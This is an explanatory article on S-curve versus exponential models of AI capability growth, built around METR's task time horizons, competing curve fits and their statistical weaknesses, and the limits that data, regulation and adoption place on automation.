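# Saturating AI Capability Curves and the Limits that Data, Regulation and Adoption Place on Automation

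## How AI capability becomes automation, and what an S-curve is

An S-curve describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as it approaches a ceiling. Biologists use it for populations that outgrow their food supply, and economists use it for the spread of new products through a market. In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), it stands for the forecast that the abilities of AI systems will level off after several years of very fast growth. Other forecasters expect the rise to continue, or to steepen once AI systems do much of the research that improves them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, called all three paths plausible up to 2030 and named shortages of data and energy as possible causes of a plateau.

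How much work AI automates is a separate question from how capable it becomes. Forecasters who disagree about AI's future capabilities often agree that training data, regulation and slow adoption will strongly influence the pace of automation.

### From capability to automation

Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A task is automated when a machine does it in practice instead of a person. Several steps lie between capability and automation, and a task can stall at any of them.

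To automate the yearly audit of a company's accounts, for example, an AI system must first be able to do the task, which includes spotting a payment with no matching invoice. It also needs data to adapt it to the job, such as examples of how the firm's auditors treat odd cases, which may be in private files or known only to the auditors. The law has to permit its use, and many countries require a licensed person to sign the audit report. An audit firm then has to adopt the system, which means paying for it, connecting it to clients' books and accepting the risk of its errors. The firm also has to reorganise the work, because if a junior auditor still goes through every line after the system has done so, the system only adds a second check and doesn't automate any of the work.

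The steps can happen in a different order. A firm that adopts early collects data by using the system, and a regulator may want a record of use before it relaxes a rule. Economists call the step that determines the speed of automation at a given moment the binding limit, because easing any other step changes little.

Augmentation usually means that a person still does the task and the machine helps. *The Capability Ladder* (2026), a paper on training workers for AI, distinguishes both automation and augmentation from displacement, which is the net fall in demand for labour after savings on some tasks and higher productivity on others have taken effect. Automation and augmentation are hard to tell apart in data. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) separated them by counting an AI output as a success only if experts judged that it needed no human intervention.

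Exposure is a looser term, and published figures for it do not all measure the same thing. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) defines a task's exposure as the share of its content that current AI systems could perform. This covers only capability, and the paper warns that it measures neither adoption nor an effect on employment. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 3. A task gets a 1 if the technology may help but does not materially reduce human labour, and a 2 if people could hand over a real share of the core work. It does not allow a high score where cost, reliability, workflow or conditions in the country are an obstacle. A task can therefore be highly exposed by the public-sector study's definition and still get a 1 in the *Atlas*, even if both assess AI's capability the same way.

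### The logistic equation

The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published the standard equation for an S-curve in 1838, as a model of population growth. For a quantity C that changes over time t, it reads:

dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K)

The left side is the speed at which C grows. On the right, the term rC alone would give exponential growth, in which a quantity grows in proportion to its own size and so doubles in a fixed time (ln 2 divided by r). The bracket is the brake, and K is the ceiling. While C is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the brake does almost nothing. When C reaches K, the bracket is zero and growth stops. The solution is:

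C(t) = K / (1 + A·e^(−rt)), with A = (K − C₀)/C₀

where C₀ is the starting value. As C climbs from 0 to K, its speed of growth rises and then falls, with the peak exactly at K/2. That is the inflection point. Before it, each year adds more than the last; after it, each year adds less. Growth in percentage terms behaves differently, since it declines from the very beginning, though at first too little for anyone to notice.

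Suppose C starts at 1 and doubles every year while it is small (r = 0.693).

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91.2 |

With a ceiling of 100, the inflection comes after about 6.6 years, and with a ceiling of 1,000, after almost ten. In year 4, a measurement error of 15% would hide the differences among all three columns. By year 10, the largest figure is eleven times the smallest. The early part of a logistic curve therefore gives very little information about its ceiling. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about its own data on AI.

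The equation also holds K fixed, but a new technique can raise it. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) allows for this by multiplying one S-curve for basic language models by another for models trained to reason.

### Four different S-curves

Writers on AI apply the S-curve to at least four relationships, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

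| Curve | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Difficulty of the task | Share of attempts that one AI system completes | 100% |
| Capability | Date | Score of the best AI systems | Depends on the measure |
| Automation | Date | Share of tasks that machines do without a person | 100% or less |
| Adoption | Date | Share of firms that use AI | 100% or less |

The success curve plots an AI system's success rate against task difficulty rather than time, and it falls from near 100% on easy tasks towards zero on hard ones. Each system has its own curve, and a better system's curve lies further to the right. Capability could therefore keep improving without slowing, even though every system's curve is flat at the top. The results of Kwa and colleagues give a small example. On software tasks that take a person 30 seconds or less, the original GPT-4 of March 2023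 already succeeded 98% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement, and OpenAI's later o1 model succeeded 100% of the time. On a set of tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, the success rate rose from 23% for GPT-4 to 54% for o1.

Adoption can also reach its ceiling while automation stays low. If every firm in a country used AI to polish emails that its staff still wrote, adoption would be 100% and automation would be near zero. The same capability curve can also lead to different adoption curves in different countries. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the share probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

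An example with invented numbers shows how loosely automation can depend on capability. Suppose AI systems can do 80% of the tasks in an industry, suitable data exist for 60% of those, and the law permits 90% of what remains. Firms with 30% of the industry's work have adopted AI, and they have reorganised half of the tasks concerned. If we treat these steps as independent, which real ones are not, multiplying the shares gives 6.5% of tasks automated. Perfect capability would raise that to 8%, while adoption by every firm, with capability unchanged, would raise it to almost 22%. Automation could therefore keep growing long after capability plateaus, and capability could improve rapidly with hardly any effect on automation.

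### Measures with and without a maximum

Whether a capability curve must level off depends partly on how capability is measured. Many AI tests report the percentage of questions that a system answers correctly, which cannot exceed 100%. The newsletter Understanding AI describes one such test, MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, as saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them. Researchers responded with a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. The best model scored 13.4% when the test was released in early 2025, and a later model, Gemini 3.1, scored 44.7%. If those scores keep rising, they too will have to slow down near the top because of the test's upper limit. Once a model scores 99%, its successor can gain at most one point, however much better it is.

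A time horizon avoids this. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues. Tasks can always be longer, so the scale has no top. A system that could do everything human experts can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite horizon. Growth in time horizons can still level off, and Ge and colleagues fit a levelling curve to these same horizons.

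In practice, AI time horizons can exceed what the available tasks can reliably measure. None of the roughly 230 tasks that METR used in early 2026 took a person more than 30 hours, and METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026, METR added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

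### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original set had 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, took seconds. One of the longest was an eight-hour job to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR times skilled professionals on the tasks and defines a task's length, t, as the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no usable human time, it uses an expert's estimate.

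An AI system then tries each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. To these results METR fits a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t. Fitting finds the values of h and β that best match the passes and fails. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), which is one half. So h is the system's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

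The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate p, which Alexander Barry, in a modelling note for METR (2026), gives as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). A system with h = 2 hours and β = 0.8 has an 80% horizon of 120 minutes times (1/4)^1.25, or about 21 minutes, and should succeed on about 25% of eight-hour tasks. A successor with twice the horizon and the same β would succeed on about 36% of them. The gap between two hours and 21 minutes is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

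METR uses release dates only after this fit, when it plots each system's h against its release date to look for a trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that the model itself does not use release dates. The success curve in METR's method is logistic, but this neither implies nor rules out an S-curve of capability over time.

The choice of curve affects the estimates. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit the top and the bottom of the success curve separately. METR acknowledged in a January 2026 note that a system that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. Barry tried other reasonable curves on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon METR put at about 12 hours, and the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5. The selection of tasks matters more, often changing the estimates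 by a factor of two in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian also found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system takes to do them, which is usually several times less than a person would need. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

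An eight-hour horizon also represents much less work than an employee does in a day. The tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic score, and the human times come from people who are new to each problem. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this unfamiliarity matters, using a few real repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI systems' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times rather than the staff's.

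## Models of AI capability as one or several S-curves

Most of the argument over whether AI capability follows an S-curve concerns one small dataset, METR's time horizons. METR's own researchers found exponential growth in the data in March 2025. Less than a year later, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted S-curves to an updated version and concluded that growth had already passed its inflection point. The two groups used much the same measurements but tried different curves and measured error differently.

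### METR's exponential fit

Kwa and colleagues took the 50% time horizon, h, of each frontier model and fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

log h = a + b·d

Here d is the date the developer announced the model. If log h rises linearly with d, h grows exponentially at rate b. The estimated doubling time, based on about a dozen models released since 2019, is 207 days (roughly seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is nearly 12 doublings in a little over six years.

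The line accounted for at least 96% of the variation in log h. A linear curve and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, both fitted poorly. The researchers trusted the slope more than any single horizon, because a batch of unusually easy tasks would raise every model's horizon but leave the slope much the same. Extending the line gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for a model that can do software tasks of one working month (167 hours). They also noticed that o3 was above the line, which might mean growth had sped up since 2024.

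They explain in an appendix why they fitted no S-curve. They had only 11 frontier models for that analysis, and they expected any curve with more than two parameters to overfit, meaning it would fit chance variation in the data. They also saw no sign of levelling off, so they considered it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". The appendix contains no estimate of an inflection point, although Ge and colleagues say that it places one far in the future and rules out an early plateau for that reason.

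### One S-curve, with its inflection in June 2025

Ge and colleagues used 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Their simplest model is a single logistic curve:

h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

METR uses the same function σ for success rates, but here it is a function of date instead of task length. The ceiling is γ, and δ₁ sets the steepness. The inflection point is the date d at which δ₁d + δ₂ equals zero. The best fit put it at 6 June 2025, five months before the newest model in the data.

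Because the inflection comes at half the ceiling, the horizons of models released near the inflection date give a rough estimate of the ceiling this fit implies. OpenAI released o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, seven weeks before that date and GPT-5, with a horizon of 137 minutes, two months after it. Half the ceiling would therefore be about two hours, and the full ceiling about four. Claude Opus 4.6 soon passed that level, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

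The February 2026 paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, is more cautious than you would expect from that number. Its stated aim is to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and it calls continued exponential growth plausible. The version for the International Conference on Machine Learning later in 2026 has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The new abstract still disclaims any rigorous forecast and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

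### Base capability multiplied by reasoning

A single S-curve gives no reason why growth should slow. The same paper therefore offers a more detailed model, based on the arrival of reasoning models. Developers train these to work through a problem in a long chain of written steps before answering, and OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying model can do:

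h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here b is base capability, which comes from larger models, more data and training other than for reasoning, and r is the quality of the reasoning, which is set to zero for models without it. Both are S-curves in the release date. The hypothesis is that base capability grew exponentially until the cost of scaling became prohibitive, and that reasoning then kept the total rising. The two are multiplied rather than added because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model.

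They fitted this model to METR's record of passes and failures on individual tasks. The fit put the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. They acknowledge that they built this plateau into the model. Because the model multiplies only two S-curves, growth has to end unless another technology of similar importance arrives, and no one can tell from past horizons whether one will.

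The inflection date for reasoning is an extrapolation, since it lies more than six months after the last model in the data. The two components are also hard to separate. Every model in the dataset released after February 2025 is a reasoning model, so the data don't show what a base model of late 2025 could do on its own. The split of later progress between b and r depends heavily on the assumed shapes.

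The evidence for treating reasoning as a separate technology is stronger than the evidence for its ceiling. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared eight curves on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to earlier data and scored the curve's predictions of later data. On three of the measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. None of the eight curves levels off, so the comparison did not test for a plateau.

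### What happens when S-curves multiply

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified case with k technologies. Each contributes one logistic factor, and their inflections come at equal intervals α, where α is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Time is x, and f is overall capability as a share of its ceiling. The theorem gives bounds on f in three phases.

| Time | f(x) is at least | f(x) is at most |
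|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | ⅕ · e^(kx) · e^(−αk(k+1)/2) | e^(kx) · e^(−αk(k+1)/2) |
| jα ≤ x ≤ (j+1)α, for j = 0, 1, …, k−1 | 1/20 · e^(−α(k−j+1)(k−j)/2) | e^(−α(k−j−1)(k−j)/2) |
| x ≥ kα | ¼ | 1 |

Capability grows exponentially at rate k until any of the technologies nears its inflection. Once the last technology has passed its inflection, capability is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple. In the middle phase, f is roughly e^(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).

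A short derivation shows what this means for the middle phase. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the slope of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u). The growth rate of log capability is therefore:

d(log f)/dx = k − [σ(x − α) + σ(x − 2α) + … + σ(x − kα)]

A technology adds almost 1 to the growth rate while it is young, one half at its inflection and nearly 0 once it has saturated. Every term in the bracket rises with time, so the growth rate can only fall. Differentiating the approximation gives k − x/α, which declines steadily from k to zero. For example, if four technologies have inflections three units of time apart and capability doubles every six months at x = 0, the doubling time is about 7 months at the first inflection, 9.5 at the second, 16 at the third and 43 at the fourth.

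The paper describes this phase as exponential growth whose base shrinks as the components plateau. On a logarithmic plot, however, such growth bends downwards throughout. With a fixed set of logistic factors, the percentage growth rate can never rise, and the plotted line cannot stay straight for long once the factors begin to saturate.

### How a succession of technologies can look exponential

The theorem assumes that every technology contributes to growth from the start, even those whose inflection points are far off. In the model Ge and colleagues fitted to the data, by contrast, reasoning begins to multiply base capability only when the first reasoning model appears. This difference makes sustained exponential growth possible.

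Suppose that a new technology arrives every two years and that each one multiplies capability by eight before it saturates. Capability then doubles every eight months on average as long as new technologies keep arriving. A logarithmic plot would show a series of small S-curves along a rising straight line. If one technology failed to arrive, growth would stop when its predecessor saturated.

When the contributions of successive technologies add up, each must be much larger than the last for the total to grow almost exponentially. Evenly spaced S-curves with ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 add up to something close to an exponential, while equal ceilings give a straight line. The whole sequence may also level off. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, cites work by Theodore Modis in which one large S-curve breaks down into a cascade of smaller ones.

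The airspeed record is a familiar illustration. It rose from 38 mph with the Wright brothers' Flyer III in 1905 to 2,193 mph with an SR-71 Blackbird in 1976, an average of one doubling every 12 years. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the rise to three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. No better technology replaced the Blackbird's generation, and the 1976 record still stands. Had the doublings continued, the record would now be almost 40,000 mph, well above the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

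The steps were also irregular. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* found that a 1956 flight by the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, brought as much progress as 19 years at the earlier pace. Average growth in the record rose from 16 mph a year to 129 mph a year. A forecaster who fitted a curve in 1955 would have missed this, even though jets had been flying for over a decade.

Particle accelerators have a similar history. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) attributes the growth in their energy mainly to a succession of new technologies, and much less to improvements in existing machines. In both cases, a long exponential trend came from repeated invention. The trend did not guarantee that another invention would follow, but the limits of each technology did not show when the whole trend would end.

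### How well the curves fit

Ge and colleagues compare five models by mean squared error, the average squared gap between each model's curve and METR's horizons. They give no unit, but the figures only make sense in minutes squared, because hours squared would imply a typical error of five hours, longer than any horizon in their data. The square root of each figure is therefore a typical error in minutes.

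| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error | What the fitting used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes | Horizons |
| Base × reasoning, as S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes | Passes and failures |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes | Logarithms of horizons |
| Base × reasoning, as splines (flexible curves) | 511.80 | 23 minutes | Passes and failures |
| Base × reasoning, as exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes | Passes and failures |

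The S-curves fit best, but much of their advantage comes from how the table measures error. A curve that is 20% too low for every model misses GPT-2's horizon by 0.4 seconds and GPT-5's by 27 minutes. After squaring, the miss on GPT-5 counts about 17 million times as much, so giving GPT-2 a horizon of zero would barely worsen a curve's result. In logarithms, which METR uses, the two misses would count equally.

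The bend in the single S-curve therefore depends on the newest few models. Their horizons, measured in minutes, rise roughly in a straight line, as the middle of a logistic curve does. On a log scale, growth over the same period appears to accelerate. The horizon went from 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, doubling about every four and a half months, compared with METR's long-run figure of seven. At its inflection, a logistic curve grows at half its initial percentage rate. If one S-curve described the whole period since 2019, doubling times in mid-2025 should have been about twice as long as in the early years, but they were shorter.

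Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in a horizon is also multiplicative. For GPT-5, the choice of tasks changes the estimated horizon by a factor of two, or more than an hour, so the measurements are far too imprecise to justify a fit to within five minutes. But logarithms also have a problem because, as Nguyen and Fithian showed, equal multiples are not equal steps in difficulty.

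The models also differ in their number of parameters. METR's exponential has two, the single S-curve three and the product of S-curves six, all fitted to 15 data points. An S-curve with a high enough ceiling can closely match an exponential, so if both are fitted to the same data by minimising the same error, the S-curve will fit at least as well whether or not capability has a ceiling. A fair comparison for the single S-curve would be an exponential fitted directly to the horizons in minutes, which the table doesn't include.

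The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. The model with two exponentials becomes METR's plain exponential as γ₂ approaches zero, so it could have matched METR's error almost exactly. Its error is more than eight times as large because it was fitted to passes and failures, which did not keep the gap in minutes small. The row is therefore poor evidence against exponential growth.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They say that the comparison is unfair because the models minimise different errors. They also say that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it and that their own models have more parameters. They conclude that new data should decide between the forecasts. The 2018 study of accelerators gives an example of such a test. For the total number of accelerators, it used logistic curves with four assumed ceilings because the real ceiling was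 unknown. Its logistic model had an average error of 12% on data left out of the fit, compared with 16% for an exponential and 25% for a straight line.

### Counting AI systems

Another approach covers the whole history of AI and adds S-curves together. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted a "multi-logistic" curve to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023:

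L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave of AI has its own ceiling aᵢ, midpoint mᵢ and width wᵢ. The fit has three waves.

| Wave | Ceiling, in systems | Midpoint | Width w, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI | 15 | 1957 | 2.3 |
| Second wave | 63 | 1993 | 7.3 |
| Deep learning | 1,665 | 2024 | 4.3 |

The paper defines σ, a measure of spread, as πw/√3, and treats a wave as exhausted 2σ after its midpoint, when it has reached about 97% of its ceiling. For deep learning, that is 2040. As a check, the paper fits a single logistic curve to the cumulative number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023, which gives a midpoint in late 2024 and an end in 2036. It concludes that the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough. It also considers a technological singularity, in which AI comprehensively overtakes people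 and transforms society irreversibly, unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Both midpoints fall after the data end. By 2023, the fitted deep-learning wave had covered only about 42% of its height, so its ceiling is largely an extrapolation. The multi-logistic curve fitted much better than a plain exponential, accounting for 99.96% of the variation in the count of systems against 94.5%. But it has ten parameters, and cumulative counts are easy to fit closely because they can never fall. A log-periodic power law, a curve best known from research on financial bubbles, fitted almost as well, although its growth typically speeds up towards a critical date instead of levelling off. On the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and for which lower is better, the multi-logistic curve scored 168.6 and the power law 168.9.

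Even a perfect fit would reveal little about capability, because a chess program and a general-purpose language model each add one to the count. If a company released three models a year, each with twice the time horizon of the one before, the count would rise in a straight line while the horizon grew eightfold every year. Counts of papers depend on how many researchers there are and what their employers let them publish. Jin and colleagues therefore have evidence about the volume of AI research and development, which may well peak before capability does. If one general model replaced dozens of specialised ones, the number of new systems could fall because capability had risen.

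## Whether the data show a ceiling on capability

Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curves to models released up to November 2025. Over the following year, METR's time horizons kept growing at least as fast as before and passed the levels at which those curves flatten. This growth makes a ceiling of a few hours very unlikely for software tasks that a program can score, but it is much weaker evidence against a ceiling of several months.

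### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Take again the two logistic curves that start at 1 and have ceilings of 100 and 1,000. If E is the value that pure exponential growth would have reached by a given date, the logistic solution becomes:

C = E / (1 + (E − 1)/K)

After three doublings, E is 8 and the curves are at about 7.5 and 7.9. Although one ceiling is ten times the other, the curves differ by only 6%, which is well within measurement error. After nine doublings, E is 512 and the curves are at about 84 and 339. They are easy to tell apart by then, but the lower curve is already most of the way to its ceiling.

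Solving the same formula for the ceiling gives K = (E − 1)/(E/C − 1). If E is 8, a measured C of 7.5 implies a ceiling of 105, 7.9 implies 553, and 8 implies no ceiling. METR warns that small differences in the data could also produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings, in a logistic fit to its own horizons.

Errors in time horizons are far larger than 6%. If a single estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, it cannot distinguish exponential from logistic growth until the exponential is twice as high as the logistic curve, at about the inflection point. A series of estimates does better because some of the errors cancel out. But a logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling is growing only 10% more slowly than it would without a ceiling, and METR's data are too noisy to show that difference. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision of its estimates, the confidence interval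 for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days.

Fits to the real data also have this problem. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four reasonable growth models to the revised horizons. The models matched the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Time horizons in 2026

For the January revision, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new set lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks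 probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of this apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks.

| Model | Date of METR's figure | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
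| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | wide; beyond the reliable range |

The single S-curve implies a ceiling of about four hours. Opus 4.5 was already above that ceiling, although its interval extends below it. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, and its whole interval is above four hours.

The speed of this rise surprised at least one professional forecaster, Cotra of METR. In mid-January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, Cotra considered this much too low and guessed over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

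Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next major update, with its longer and more open-ended tasks, on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, horizons on some kinds of task were still growing exponentially. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites the news site The Information for a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about one working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That horizon is at the top of Cotra's January range and well short of the March guess.

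A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the January figures of 89 and 131 days. That comparison shows no sign of a slowdown, but the average could hide a recent one. Going from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to a 40-hour week takes almost three doublings, or one every four months over the year to November. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours takes fewer than two, or roughly one every five months. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time since February was only about three months. The change of task set makes these comparisons even rougher.

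### What the S-curve models would need

The model that multiplies base capability by reasoning allowed for more growth than the single S-curve did. It put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, after which the contribution of reasoning could at most double. Base capability was already past its own inflection point, so it could not double again. Total growth in the horizon after June 2026 would therefore be less than fourfold.

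METR's original exponential, which the model follows until about July 2026, reaches about four hours in June 2026. By a rough calculation, the model's ceiling is therefore below about 16 hours, or about 25 if we add the 55% that GPT-5 gained from the new tasks. A horizon of one working week exceeds both figures. The model also implies that the doubling time should have lengthened throughout 2026, but the November figure is about half the original seven months.

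The model could still hold if it included a third S-curve, which would raise the total. That curve might represent AI's own contribution to AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers this contribution the main reason that progress at Anthropic is still running at a faster pace.

Anyone can add a component after a forecast has failed, and with enough components a product of S-curves can match almost any history. To make a forecast that new data could refute, supporters of the model would have to name the next component in advance and say when it will arrive and how much it will add. The record of 2026 therefore counts heavily against the dates that Ge and colleagues estimated, but not against their broader idea that AI advances through a succession of technologies, each with its own limit.

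### When the test reaches its ceiling first

Scores on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, flatten like the top half of an S-curve because the test has little room left for higher scores. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately.

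METR's measure saturates differently, by becoming less precise. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires both shorter tasks that it usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. Once failures become rare, the data place little upper limit on the estimate. Of the 19 software tasks that Cotra counted as taking people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 completed all but five at least some of the time. The upper end of its interval is therefore 66 hours, more than five times the estimate.

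Single tasks and small modelling choices then have a large effect on the estimates. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to eight or 20. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which shortened the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

By June, even METR's hardest tasks could not set an upper limit on capability. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of them before its release, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on additional information from Anthropic. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and saw it misread subtle instructions and focus on the wrong measures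 of success in an open-ended research task.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Nguyen and Fithian say METR typically collects about four attempts per task, which would cost $32,000 or more. Few experienced programmers could take a month away from their jobs to do it.

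Very long tasks may also measure something different. A team can usually split a month-long software project into smaller pieces and work on them in parallel. Cotra suggests that AI systems able to complete 80-hour tasks consistently might make progress on projects of almost any size, with some systems dividing up the work and others doing the parts. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. If it worked even partly, a modest improvement in capability could raise horizons sharply. METR tries to guard against this by excluding tasks that split trivially into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task.

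### How uncertain human times affect the trend

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it. For 29% of METR's tasks, those times are expert estimates rather than measurements. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks, and only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured times.

METR treats the average time people took to complete each task successfully as exact. It ignores the people who tried and failed, and the uncertainty from having only a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, tested how much this matters by carrying these uncertainties through to the time horizons.

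| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people | Horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version because it depends on the ratios between horizons. If every recorded time were twice the true one, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but those ratios would stay the same.

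An error distorts the trend only if it varies with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could not be tested with the available data. Their times would then be too short, so the newest models' measured horizons would be too low and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. Expert estimates of task length could cause the opposite error if they are too high for the longest tasks. But to make a real plateau look exponential, that error would have to keep growing with each new model, at the same pace as the measured horizons.

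### Tasks that need judgement

A plateau could also be limited to work that METR's standard tasks leave out. Developers have made rapid progress in coding and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. This method works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, and is harder to use for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

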